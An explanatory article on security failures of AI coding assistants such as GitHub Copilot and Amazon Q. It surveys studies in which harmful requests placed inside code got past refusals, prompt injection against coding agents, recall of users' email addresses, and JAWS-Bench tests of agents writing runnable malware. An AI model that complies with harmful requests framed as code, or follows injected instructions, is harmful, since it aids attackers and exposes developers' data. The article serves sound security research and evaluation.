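# Jailbreak and data extraction vulnerabilities in AI coding assistants

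## How coding assistants work and where they can fail

An AI coding assistant helps people write software by sending their code and questions to a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. GitHub Copilot, made by the code-hosting company GitHub, is among the most widely used. GitHub reported that it had more than 20 million users in *Copilot*, a blog post from October 2025. Amazon Q, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do similar work. The companies behind these products train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware, and try to keep personal data, passwords and other people's private code out of the answers. Researchers have found ways around both protections.

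### Three kinds of assistant

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts coding assistants into three generations: completion tools from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and coding agents from 2024. Earlier generations are still in use, and the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, describes all three working side by side in the same window.

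A completion tool suggests the next lines of code as the developer types. The suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. The tool cannot run anything, but it uses more than the current line. Microsoft's developer training unit *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* lists the code on both sides of the cursor, the file's name and type, neighbouring open tabs, and the project's structure and file paths. Everything sent to the model with a request is the model's context.

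A chat assistant answers questions in a conversation and uses a larger context. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, a public description of the product and its limits, this context also includes the repository (the project's stored code and history), earlier messages and, if an administrator allows it, web search results. The search results matter for security because they can contain text written by strangers.

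A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Makers restrict their agents to different degrees, even within one company. GitHub's Copilot CLI runs in the developer's own terminal. By default it can access only the folder where it started, and it asks before changing files or running commands that may be dangerous. But developers who want it to work unattended typically grant it full permissions, according to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents. The Copilot cloud agent works in an environment that GitHub destroys afterwards. It can access only one repository, and a firewall limits which outside addresses it can contact.

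### One request through a completion tool

*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a completion tool into four stages. A developer might, for instance, open a file called invoices.py and type the first line of a function that adds sales tax.

1. **Input collection.** The editor plug-in gathers the context: the half-written function, the rest of the file, the file name and perhaps a second open file that holds the tax rates.
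2. **Preprocessing.** The tool assembles this material into one prompt. In Microsoft's account of Copilot, a proxy server then blocks attempts to manipulate the system, and a further filter screens for hateful content and personal data before the model receives anything.
3. **The model.** The model writes the suggestion one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one.
4. **Output post-processing.** The tool ranks candidate suggestions by confidence, formats them and filters them. Copilot's checks cover offensive content and common security bugs, and administrators can also block suggestions that closely match public code. The tool cuts short or discards whatever fails. The rest appears as dimmed text under the developer's first line.

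The third stage needs a little more detail, because both safety training and memorisation happen there. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole suggestion y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt p is the product of the steps:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), chat models do poorly at filling a gap in the middle of a file, repeating the code before the cursor or overwriting the code after it. GitHub therefore trained a separate model for Copilot's completions.

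Cheng and colleagues described the products of 2024, and GitHub has since documented tighter limits. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, its name for completions, states that the model may return only code edits within a defined window, and that standing instructions require a set refusal when a request may breach content policy. This is GitHub's own description of the design, and only tests can show how often the design works.

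### Why the safeguards may be weaker for code

Completion tools have to be quick because a suggestion is useless once the developer has typed the line. According to QCon's speaker page for David Cheney, who led work on Copilot's proxy server, the average response to a completion request took under 200 milliseconds in November 2024. GitHub wrote in an October 2025 post that most Copilot responses appeared in under 400 milliseconds. The two figures measure different things and do not show a slowdown; GitHub reported a 35% cut in completion delay that same month. A thorough check, such as a second language model that reads each suggestion before the developer does, would have to fit inside that time. Cheng and colleagues inferred from what the products blocked that completion tools rely mainly on lists of sensitive words. They propose a fast keyword sort at the input stage, with slower checks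 only for the requests it marks as risky.

Speed is less of a reason for minimal filtering in chat tools and agents, because people will wait several seconds for a chat answer and an agent may work on a task for much longer. A second explanation concerns training and applies to all three kinds of tool.

Developers of language models commonly teach refusal through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model towards answers that the second predicts will rate well. The rated material is mostly conversation, so the training to refuse may not carry over to a harmful request that arrives as unfinished code. *CodeAttack* (2024) was an early statement of this idea. In its tests, rewriting requests as code got past the safety training of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all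 long since superseded, more than 80% of the time. The protection was weaker when the input looked less like ordinary language. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) report in *CodeMimicry* that safety training still fails to transfer from language to code.

The gap seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) cite their own unpublished benchmark, which compared how thirteen coding models responded to requests for harmful explanations and matched requests for harmful programs. The models refused the explanations almost every time, but their refusal rates for the programs were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. These numbers deserve some caution until the benchmark is public. Still, at least one model treated the two kinds of request nearly alike, so the gap is probably not inherent in code.

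*CodeAttack* also offers a rival hypothesis, that training on code biases models towards finishing the program, and that this bias outweighs their safety training. This is consistent with GitHub's account of its completion model, which describes rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness but none for declining, although the company runs separate safety tests when it changes the base model. Both hypotheses can be true. The first suggests adding code to the safety training, and the second suggests changing what the completion model is rewarded for.

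### Jailbreaks, recalled data and prompt injection

It is easy to run together three failures that have different causes and different victims.

| Failure | Who causes it | Source of the output | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's general abilities | The refusal; the harm falls on whoever the user targets |
| Recall of memorised data | Any user, on purpose or by accident | The training data | Personal data, credentials or code of people who may never have used the tool |
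| Prompt injection | A third party | The context of the current session | The developer's own code, files and credentials |

A jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce output its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the user, who receives the output they requested.

Memorisation is when a model stores specific training text and can later reproduce it. Deliberately obtaining such text is called training data extraction, but a developer can also come across it during ordinary work. The text can include credentials (passwords, access keys and tokens that open an account or service), because programmers sometimes leave them in the published code that models learn from.

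In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the assistant follows them. This works because a language model processes instructions and data through the same network, as Maloyan and Namiot point out, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. The model has no firm way to tell a developer's request from a sentence in a file. Maloyan and Namiot call this indirect prompt injection. Their "direct" form, in which hostile text arrives through the main input channel, overlaps with jailbreaking.

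A prompt injection can do much more through an agent than through a completion tool. It can make a completion tool produce a bad suggestion, which the developer may notice, but it can make an agent open a file of passwords and send the contents elsewhere. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* lists prompt injection and access to sensitive information as separate risks. The firewall addresses access to sensitive information, and the agent addresses prompt injection by filtering out hidden characters that could conceal instructions.

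Defences against one failure do little to prevent the others. For example, removing passwords from the training data does not protect a password in a file that is currently open, and a firewall around an agent does not change what its model memorised during training.

### Malicious code and insecure code

"Code security" has two meanings in this literature, and Young and Moody call the corresponding tests refusal evaluation and vulnerability evaluation. Refusal evaluation concerns deliberate misuse. The tester requests something harmful, such as a program that secretly records keystrokes, and scores whether the model complies or refuses. Vulnerability evaluation concerns accidental flaws, so the tester might request a login page and audit the code for holes that an intruder could use. Young and Moody found that a substantial fraction of the benchmarks presented as code security tests are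 vulnerability evaluations. Jailbreaking concerns only refusal, and a model could do well on one type of evaluation and badly on the other.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts judged to have produced the forbidden result:

ASR = S / T

where S is the number of successes and T the number of attempts. Suppose, to invent an example, that testers write 40 harmful requests and try each one five times. That makes 200 attempts. If 30 of them yield harmful output, the attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%.

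The same experiment can give other numbers. If those 30 successes came from 18 different requests, testers who count a request as broken once any of its five tries succeeds would report 18/40, or 45%. The refusal rate can also differ from the failure rate, because some failed attempts aren't refusals. If 120 of the 170 failed attempts were refusals and 50 were broken or irrelevant code, the refusal rate would be 60%, not 85%. The results also depend on what counts as harmful, which is often decided by a judge model, a second language model that reads the outputs. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it OpenAI's usage policy. How far to trust such judges is disputed.

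### Where a realistic email address comes from

Leaks are harder to count than jailbreaks because the same output can have several sources. If a completion tool fills in an email address made up of a first name, a surname and a popular mail provider, it may have copied the address from another open file, in which case the address didn't come from the model's training. Otherwise, the model may have memorised the address, guessed it from a pattern, or made it up.

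A coding assistant may hallucinate an address, which means it invents one that looks real. Testers therefore call a leak confirmed only when they have matched the output to a real source. Even then, the match doesn't prove that the model memorized the address, because an invented address can belong to someone by coincidence.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, showed that a language model can produce correct email addresses by guessing as well as from memory. They took 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the published emails of the Enron company, which were in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. They left out Enron's own addresses because the pattern was too obvious. When the largest model received the 200 tokens that came just before an address in the training data, it completed 285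 addresses correctly, or 8.8%. Of these, 42 fitted no standard naming pattern, which is good evidence of memorisation. With only a name, the best prompt recovered 1.24%. Accuracy rose to 37% when the prompt included the right mail domain and five examples, but a simple rule that applied common naming patterns scored 47% with the same information, so the model's highest score depended least on memorisation.

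Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models trained on public web text for leaks in 32 languages. Roughly 80% of the addresses that their models recovered from names were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign closely resembled the name in the prompt. Prompts that quoted the preceding training text succeeded mostly when that text already gave away much of the answer. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the privacy risk. Their criticism of the method seems right, but it is less reassuring about current coding assistants, because the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and did not specialize in code, and Huang and colleagues had found that recall grows with model size.

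Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that proof of memorization requires the model to give a training text a higher probability, calculated as the product above, than it gives comparable text it cannot have seen. They tested this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, using passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced ten-token endings from unseen passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data. So about a quarter of the apparent recall at that length was just predictable text, and an email address is often no longer than ten tokens.

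A correctly guessed address may be as unwelcome to its owner as a memorised one. The difference matters more to the company that trained the model, because deleting the address from the training data would prevent the model from recalling it but not from guessing it. Guessing is easier to rule out for credentials, because a long random access key can't be worked out from a naming convention. When a model outputs a key that exactly matches a real one, it almost certainly either memorised the key or copied it from the context.

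## The 2024 tests of GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q

In August 2024, Cheng and colleagues released a study of two completion tools, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Q, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it the following April. The team first tried to make both tools write forbidden content, then tried to extract real GitHub users' details from Copilot. The jailbreak success rate reached 99.4% on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. Copilot also produced 54 real email addresses and 314 "physical addresses" that the team linked to GitHub usernames.

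The jailbreak rates seem to describe the two products accurately as they were in 2024. The figures on users' data are much harder to interpret, mainly because the team reported no baseline for how many of those details a program without access to the training data would have guessed correctly.

### The jailbreak tests

The test set contained 80 harmful requests in four categories of forbidden content. Cheng and colleagues placed the requests in code and project context instead of asking in chat. They ran repeated trials because a model can respond differently to the same input. They used GPT-4 to evaluate each output against OpenAI's usage policy.

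The overall success rate was 99.4%. If each of the 80 requests got the same number of trials, every one must have succeeded at least once, because a request that always failed would have limited the rate to 79/80, or 98.75%. In that case, no category of content was fully protected.

Amazon Q's 46.3% is more ambiguous, because two very different patterns could produce it. Perhaps 37 of the 80 requests succeeded every time and the other 43 never did. Or perhaps every request succeeded a little less than half the time, in which case a user only has to try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries would be

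1 − (1 − 0.463)³ ≈ 0.845

or about 85%. The truth probably lies between these two patterns, which would mean that Amazon Q gave less protection against a persistent user than the rate per attempt suggests.

The programming language also made a large difference. When the team tested Amazon Q with Go, a common language for server software, the success rate rose from 46.3% to 71.3%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if repeated trials of a request add no information, which leaves a sample of only 80, the 95% margins of error are about 11 points either side of the lower rate and 10 either side of the higher one, so the two ranges don't overlap. Amazon's filters, the model's safety training, or both probably covered Go less well. Users can choose the language, so the higher figure is the better guide to what Amazon Q would let through.

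These were the best results Cheng and colleagues obtained. Other ways of placing the requests in code and context succeeded less often. Reporting the best rate first is reasonable, since a determined user will settle on whatever works. But 99.4% is not the chance that an arbitrary harmful request gets through, and it does not measure how often harmful text appears in ordinary programming.

The team also gave harmful requests written as code to three general-purpose models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that the method worked on them as well. The GPT-3.5 test is the most informative about Copilot because, according to GitHub's *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025), the completion model that Copilot used until March 2025 was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of Copilot's weakness may therefore come from that model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that modern language models in general handle code less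 safely than they should. That seems right, but the comparison can't show how much the product contributed, because a company adds its own instructions, filters and further training to a base model, and the tests changed all of these at once.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since reported the same general weakness. It found that users can get harmful content from coding assistants by misusing auto-complete.

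### How much harm the jailbreak rate measures

A judge model makes mistakes, and a lenient judge would inflate the success rate. Leniency probably doesn't explain Copilot's score, however, because the same judge turned down more than half of Amazon Q's attempts. If GPT-4 was about equally strict with both products, it can have wrongly accepted at most 46.3% of harmless outputs. Even with a judge that poor, the share of Copilot's attempts that really broke the policy would be at least

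1 − 0.006 / (1 − 0.463) ≈ 0.989

or 98.9%. This does depend on the judge having been equally strict. Amazon Q's failed attempts may have been plain refusals, which are easy to reject, while harmless text from Copilot may have looked more suspicious. Human ratings of a sample from each product would show whether this happened.

A bigger limitation is that the judge assessed output against a usage policy, which does not establish that a program would run. Much of the harmful output was prose inside code, not malware. Such text can break a usage policy without giving anyone a new ability. For example, Copilot's user could have written an offensive paragraph unaided. Instructions for a crime matter more, but only if they are correct and specific.

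Later testers have used stricter definitions of a successful jailbreak. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), for example, tested Copilot's chat assistant with newer models and counted a response only if it was specific, actionable and did what the request asked. Two experts checked the outputs. Some of the 2024 successes would probably fail by that standard. The number would depend on the category, because a request for hateful text is easier to satisfy in full than one for working technical instructions.

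The 99.4% figure is good evidence that Copilot's refusals did not work when a request was presented as code, but weak evidence of how much practical help a criminal would have received. The failed refusals alone are a serious problem for a company that sells a coding assistant, since the product refused almost nothing in the test set.

### Usernames, email addresses and locations

In the second half of the study, Copilot generated 2,704 GitHub usernames, of which 2,173 belonged to real accounts. Cheng and colleagues compared the email addresses and locations that Copilot gave for these users with those on their public profiles, to see whether it put the right details next to the right username. This was a narrower test than the 2023 audit *CodexLeaks*, which looked for personal data in code from an earlier Copilot model.

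Only some profiles allowed a check. Of the real accounts, 712 displayed an email address, and Copilot's address matched exactly in 54 cases. A location appeared on 1,109 profiles. Copilot's answer matched 100 of these exactly and another 214 in part, which makes up the 314 "physical addresses". The rates depend heavily on which group goes in the denominator:

| Denominator | Email, exact match | Location, exact match | Location, exact or partial match |
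| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 2,704 generated usernames | 2.0% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| The 2,173 real accounts | 2.5% | 4.6% | 14.5% |
| Accounts that displayed the detail (712 for email, 1,109 for location) | 7.6% | 9.0% | 28.3% |

Cheng and colleagues report an email rate of 7.58% (54/712). This is the right figure for the accuracy of Copilot's answers because it excludes accounts where the team had nothing to compare them with. Someone harvesting addresses would care more about the number of confirmed addresses per username entered, which is closer to the rate of 2.0% (54/2,704). For the real accounts, the rate is at least 2.5% (54/2,173), which counts every address the team couldn't check as wrong, although some may have been right.

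All three rates also mean less to a harvester, who does not know which answers are correct. Among the accounts that could be checked, Copilot gave about twelve addresses that did not match the profile for every one that did. The profile is a more reliable source for anyone who wants to contact a particular user.

The "physical addresses" were matched against the location on GitHub profiles, which GitHub's developer documentation describes as text that the user sets. It can be a street address, a city, a country or a joke. A match therefore shows that Copilot gave some or all of the same text as the user, but not that it revealed where anyone lives. A partial match could reveal even less. For a hypothetical profile that read "Porto, Portugal", the answer "Portugal" would match in part but only narrow the person down to about ten million people. Since 214 of the 314 matches were partial, "314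 profile locations, most of them matched in part" would have been a more accurate headline.

The email matches are more specific and count as confirmed leaks, but the source was public. GitHub returns an account's email address only if the owner has chosen to display it, so all 54 people had put the address on their profile by the time the team checked.

A leak does less harm when the information is already public, but it can still do some. Huang and colleagues point out that a language model can change how public information is used, for instance by spreading details beyond the purpose their owner shared them for. Someone who deletes an address from their profile also can't delete it from a trained model. But the same researchers argue that a model adds little to an attacker's abilities if the attacker can find the address by searching. In the Copilot test, an attacker could have found it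 by visiting one profile page.

### Whether Copilot remembered or guessed

Cheng and colleagues describe the second half of their study as training data extraction, which implies that Copilot had memorised the details. This is possible, because GitHub trains its models on public repositories, where programmers' names and addresses are common in licence notices and lists of contributors. But they do not report how often a guess from a username, or a location picked by chance, would have been right.

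About 80% of the usernames that Copilot generated were real, but this does not by itself show that Copilot had memorized them. GitHub had more than 100 million accounts by then, so a large share of short, plausible usernames were already taken. To interpret the 80%, one would have to build usernames from common first names, surnames and digits and count how many exist. If 70% of those were real, Copilot's result would be unremarkable.

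Email addresses have the same problem, because many people use one name across several services. A program that added the most popular mail provider's domain to each username would match Copilot's score if 54 of the 712 people had an address of that form. That is a low threshold, and the team could have checked whether it was met using only the data it had already collected.

The naming-pattern rule that Huang and colleagues used two years earlier was a baseline of this kind, and Cheng and colleagues cite their paper. Even without any example addresses, the rule got 15.75% right, against 11.77% for the largest language model Huang and colleagues tested. A language model can therefore score above 10% on this task without doing better than a rule that uses no memorized personal data. The result does not carry over directly to Copilot, which had a username to work with but no given domain.

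One way to separate the two explanations is to look at how much of the answer was already in the question. Luo and colleagues propose a measure for this:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of the target

They then count correct answers only among cases where the overlap is low. For their largest model, prompts that led to a correct email address had an average overlap of 0.90 with that address, while prompts that failed averaged 0.50. When the overlap was below 0.5, the model got almost none right.

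The same measure would be easy to apply to the 54 addresses from Copilot. For an invented user called tanyaokafor, the username would be compared only with the part of the address before the @ sign. If the address begins with "tanyaokafor", the overlap is 1 (11/11), and anyone could have guessed it. If it begins with "bluekettle7", the longest shared run is a single letter, so the overlap is about 0.09 (1/11), and a correct answer would be very hard to explain without memorisation. If most of the 54 matches resembled the first case, they would support the sceptics, but even ten like the second would be good evidence for Cheng and colleagues.

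However, an address that is easy to guess may still have come from memory, which favours the original claim. When Huang and colleagues gave their largest model a name but no domain, the best prompt recovered 40 addresses, of which 36 followed a standard naming pattern and so looked like guesses. They then repeated the test with 3,238 addresses that had never been in the training data. Accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, or roughly 6 addresses. Most of the 40 had therefore depended on training, even though they looked like guesses.

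This kind of control would be more informative than the overlap measure. It would suit Copilot well because GitHub constantly gains new users, and a model can't have memorised the profile of someone who joined after its training data was collected. Testers could give Copilot the usernames of new accounts that display an email address and compare the hit rate with the 7.58% for the original group. They would have to match the two groups for country and style of username, because newer users may choose different names. If the rate for new accounts were also around 7%, guessing would explain nearly all of the 54 original hits, whereas a rate of 1% would mean that most of them came from training.

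*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Huang and colleagues, attributes most of the correct email addresses in its best-performing tests to association rather than to guessing or word-for-word recall of a training passage. Association here means that the model had learned a link between a name and an address and could use it in a new setting. Accuracy was low when the name and the address had rarely appeared together in the training data. If Copilot behaved the same way, maintainers of popular projects, whose details appear in thousands of copies of the same file, would be at greater risk than someone with one small repository.

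The missing baseline matters even more for locations. Programmers cluster in a few countries and cities, so a model with no information about a particular user can still name a likely place. If 9% of the users who displayed a location had written the same thing, a program that always gave that answer would equal Copilot's rate of exact matches. Partial matches are even easier to get by guessing. Usernames can also improve the guesses, since a name that is common in Brazil makes a Brazilian location more likely.

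The team could have estimated how many matches were due to chance without querying Copilot again. They had 1,109 pairs of a generated location and a real one. They could have shuffled the pairs, so that each user received the location Copilot generated for someone else, and counted the matches again. This would show how many matches come from the popularity of certain places. If 80 exact matches remained after shuffling, only about 20 of the original 100 would reflect anything about the individual user. Even those 20 might come from hints in the username, so the shuffle would give an upper limit on memorisation.

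Some memorisation seems likely on the published evidence, because Copilot's model was trained on a great deal of public code, and models trained on similar data do reproduce email addresses from it. But the study does not show how many of the 54 email addresses came from training, and the evidence that the 314 locations did is weak. The safer conclusion is that Copilot gave correct public details for some real users.

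### The addresses nobody could check

The comparison with profiles could also make the leak look smaller than it was. Of the 2,173 real accounts, 1,461 displayed no email address. Copilot may have produced correct addresses for some of these people, but the team could not check. If its accuracy was the same 7.58% for this group, there would be about 111 more correct addresses, for a total of around 165.

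That estimate is probably too high, though it could be too low. People who keep an address off their profile may also keep it out of their code, which would leave a model less to memorize. But an address missing from a profile can still be public elsewhere. Git, the program GitHub uses to track versions of code, records an email address with each saved change, and many developers have exposed a private address this way without noticing. It is not publicly known whether Copilot's training data included those records.

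Old addresses cause a similar undercount. A person may have changed jobs and updated their profile after GitHub collected the training data. Copilot could then have reproduced an address that was correct when the data was collected, and the comparison would have marked it as an error.

A leak would do more damage in the unchecked cases, because people who leave the email field empty may have a reason to hide their address, while those who display it have accepted that strangers will see it. The test could confirm a leak only where the owner had already published the information, so it couldn't detect the more serious leaks. The reason is partly ethical, since confirming a hidden address usually means contacting its owner or searching for the person elsewhere. Testers can avoid this problem by planting invented people with unique addresses in the training data of a model they control, but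 outsiders can't do that with Copilot.

Correct guesses inflate the count of memorised addresses, while missing profile data prevents testers from identifying some correct answers. These errors do not cancel out, so the true count could be below 54 or well above it.

### Defences, and what they would have caught

Cheng and colleagues propose a two-stage check against jailbreaks, in which a fast keyword sort flags requests for a slower, more careful check. The sort is a weak point because a harmful request that it misses never reaches the second stage. If the sort flags 70% of harmful requests and the careful check stops 95% of those, the two together stop 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. A perfect second check would raise this only to 70%. A list of sensitive words is likely to miss requests written as code, so the sort would need to cover much more than words.

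In January 2024, GitHub added an entry to its public FAQ describing filters that block offensive language in prompts and avoid suggestions "in sensitive contexts". It acknowledged the filters' limits and wrote that it was still working on them. Seven months later, the study reported an attack success rate of 99.4%. The filters may have stopped cruder attempts, which the study did not set out to count, but they did very little against requests placed in code.

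*How GitHub Copilot handles data*, an undated guide by Salva, GitHub's then vice-president of product, gives a more detailed account. Copilot's proxy server tests each prompt for hate speech, sexual content, violence and signs of self-harm, and for relevance to programming. It applies the same two tests to the response. The relevance test may help to explain why code disguised harmful requests so effectively, since a request inside a program looks more relevant to software development than the same request in a chat window. GitHub has not published enough about the filter to confirm this.

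Salva also writes that Copilot cuts off any response containing a unique identifier, such as an email address, GitHub link, internet address or hard-coded credential. This is hard to reconcile with the 54 confirmed email addresses. GitHub may have introduced the check after the tests, or the check may have missed email addresses in the form Copilot produced. The check may also have caught many others and let these through.

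A filter on email addresses has the advantage of blocking an address whether the model memorised it, guessed it correctly or made it up. Software can recognise email addresses easily because they have a fixed form, with an @ sign and a domain. Locations have no such form, and software can't block every city and country without breaking ordinary programs. Salva's examples do not include locations, and even a perfect version of the filter would have left most of the 314 location matches untouched.

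Copilot's optional filter for public code would not have helped with either. According to Salva, it compares suggestions longer than about 150 characters with the code on GitHub, and an email address is far shorter.

Other defences act on the model itself. Huang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated text more readily, and removing long fixed formats that place a name next to an address. They also suggest differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. These defences reduce only memorisation, so the missing baseline matters in practice. If most of the 54 addresses were guesses, GitHub could spend a great deal on cleaning its training data and barely reduce the leak count, while a working output filter would remove nearly all of the addresses.

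Huang and colleagues also advise address owners, for example, to use an address that doesn't follow an obvious pattern. This protects against guessing but not against memorisation.

### How the companies responded

Neither GitHub nor Amazon appears to have responded publicly to the study. When the security company Apex reported a related jailbreak of Copilot, GitHub treated the results as off-topic chat responses rather than a security flaw, according to a Dark Reading article that CISO2CISO reposted.

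GitHub's current bug bounty rules, which govern its payments to outsiders who report security flaws, follow the same reasoning. They exclude conversations unrelated to programming, Copilot's code suggestions, and strings that look like access tokens. Anyone who finds a flaw in VS Code's inline suggestions has to report it to Microsoft, which owns and maintains that feature. A researcher who repeated the 2024 jailbreak tests today would probably earn nothing from GitHub.

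This makes some sense for jailbreaks. A bug bounty is meant for attacks that cross a security boundary, such as reading another customer's files, and a user who makes Copilot write something offensive has not crossed one. GitHub would also understandably not want to pay for every string that resembles a token, because most of them are probably made up.

The argument is less convincing for personal data. The person whose email address appears in Copilot's output may never have used Copilot, has no say in what the model learned, and won't find out that it produced the address. GitHub's rules cover the exposure of data across customers or repositories, but that category describes a break-in better than a model reproducing text it learned from public code. GitHub pays for reports of security flaws but not content problems, and a report like the one from Cheng and colleagues doesn't fit clearly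 into either category.

### What has changed since 2024

Both products have changed so much that the 2024 rates no longer describe them. GitHub began moving all users off the GPT-3.5 Turbo model on 27 March 2025, about two weeks before the AAAI proceedings came out, so the 99.4% rate was out of date almost as soon as the paper was formally published.

The replacement was GPT-4o Copilot, a version of GPT-4o mini. GitHub's *New GPT-4o Copilot code completion model available now in public preview* (2025) describes additional training on more than 275,000 public repositories in over 30 programming languages. This training matters for the second half of the study because it gave the model new chances to memorise personal details from public code. GitHub described the repositories as high-quality but did not say whether it had removed email addresses from them.

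In August 2025 GitHub replaced that model with GPT-4.1 Copilot. GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) mentions reinforcement learning from users' feedback to make suggestions more relevant, but does not mention any change to how the model refuses requests. GitHub withdrew GPT-4.1 from all of Copilot, including code completions, on 1 June 2026, and its *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) recommends GPT-5.5 instead.

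New sign-ups for Amazon Q's editor plug-ins closed on 15 May 2026, and support ends on 30 April 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Existing customers can use the plug-ins until then, and Amazon has promised to fix critical bugs. Amazon is directing customers to Kiro, a development environment built around coding agents.

No one seems to have repeated the 2024 tests on later versions of either product. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* also concerns Copilot, but it used four different models, 204 other requests and the chat assistant instead of inline completions, so a difference between its results and those of Cheng and colleagues could have many causes. Newer models may refuse far more often, and GitHub may have repaired its filters. A retest would be fairly easy, since it needs the same 80 requests and the current completion model. Repeating the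 account data test would also require a group of users who joined GitHub too recently to be in the model's training data.

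## JAWS-Bench: do coding agents produce malware that runs?

A coding agent can agree to write malware and still deliver a program that crashes. Saha and colleagues released JAWS-Bench (Jailbreaks Across WorkSpaces) in October 2025 to measure how often agents accept such requests and how often the resulting code runs. When the agents started from an empty folder, they accepted 61% of the requests, but only 27% of all requests led to a program that ran without errors.

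The lower figure is the better guide to the danger, although a program can run without errors and still do no harm.

### From counting refusals to running the code

Earlier benchmarks mostly counted refusals. *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 models 473 requests for malicious code, and the models refused 28.71% of them on average. They refused 40.36% of requests that described the program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied malicious code to complete or translate.

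GPT-4 judged the responses, and Chen and colleagues checked 269 of its labels by hand. They found 237 (88%) correct, and 29 of the 32 errors involved useless output. The human reviewers classed 38 responses as "unclear" because they were meaningless or irrelevant, and GPT-4 had labelled 27 of those harmful. Some were fragments of malicious code that made little sense alone, so a judge that only reads code can count a useless fragment as a successful attack.

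*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) included 160 malware-writing tasks, each consisting of a function's opening line and a description of what the function should do. A judge model scored how complete the resulting code was, a compiler tested whether it would execute, and VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, tested whether it looked like malware. GPT-4 completed 65.0% of the tasks according to the judge, but VirusTotal flagged only 4.4%.

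Guo and colleagues took the low detection rate as a sign of a large gap between the models' malware and malware written by people. That may be right, but the rate doesn't establish how dangerous the programs were, because antivirus products partly rely on recognising known samples and can miss new malware that works.

The same study compared nine models on their own and inside a simple agent, and all nine refused less often in the agent. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%, while Claude Opus's barely changed, from 98.9% to 96.9%. The agent received the judge's score and could revise its code to raise it, which probably inflated the quality of the results.

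### The tasks and the checks

JAWS-Bench varies how much malicious code is already in the workspace, the folder of files that the agent can read and edit. It has 464 tasks in three settings:

- **Empty workspace (182 tasks).** The agent receives only a written request. Saha and colleagues took these requests from RMCBench: 80 name the malicious purpose outright, and 102 describe the program's function without the obvious keywords. They left out RMCBench's 100 requests that use ready-made jailbreak texts.
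- **One file (100 tasks).** The agent has to complete a partly written malicious program. These appear to be RMCBench's 100 completion tasks, though Young and Moody describe them as handcrafted.
- **Several files (182 tasks).** The agent has to supply one missing function in a larger malicious project. An open model without safety training wrote the projects.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Large, and Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model worked inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The results for the two settings with existing files cover six models and omit the smaller Llama.

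Each output then went through four checks in order. The first, compliance, tested whether the agent did something other than refuse. An empty folder or an unfilled gap counted as a refusal, so a model that failed to edit the file could look cautious. Saha and colleagues say this explains the larger Llama's low score with one file.

The second check was attack success. In the empty workspace, an attack succeeded if the output contained harmful code or guidance for writing it. In the other settings, any completion counted, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves, because they completed a malicious program. Compliance and attack success are therefore close in those settings partly by definition. The judge's instructions closely follow RMCBench's, so the judge may also count useless fragments as harmful.

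The last two checks tested whether the code had valid syntax, meaning that it followed the grammar of its programming language, and whether it ran without errors. A second agent inspected the files, worked out how to start the program and tried to run it. But its instructions also allowed it to simulate a run, and in the paper's sample verdict it predicted that a program would crash instead of recording a crash. Some of the execution results may therefore be predictions by a language model.

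### What happens to 100 attempts

Suppose that someone makes 100 attempts in each setting and gets exactly the average results:

| Attempts that pass each check | Empty workspace | One file | Several files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent accepts the task | 61 | 78 | 84 |
| The judge finds the output harmful | 58 | 71 | 74 |
| The code has valid syntax | 52 | 26 | 60 |
| The program runs without errors | 27 | 4 | 31 |

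In the empty workspace, the agent refuses 39 of 100 requests and accepts 61. Of the accepted requests, 3 produce nothing harmful, 6 produce code with invalid syntax, and 25 produce code that fails when it runs. The remaining 27, fewer than half of those accepted, produce runnable programs.

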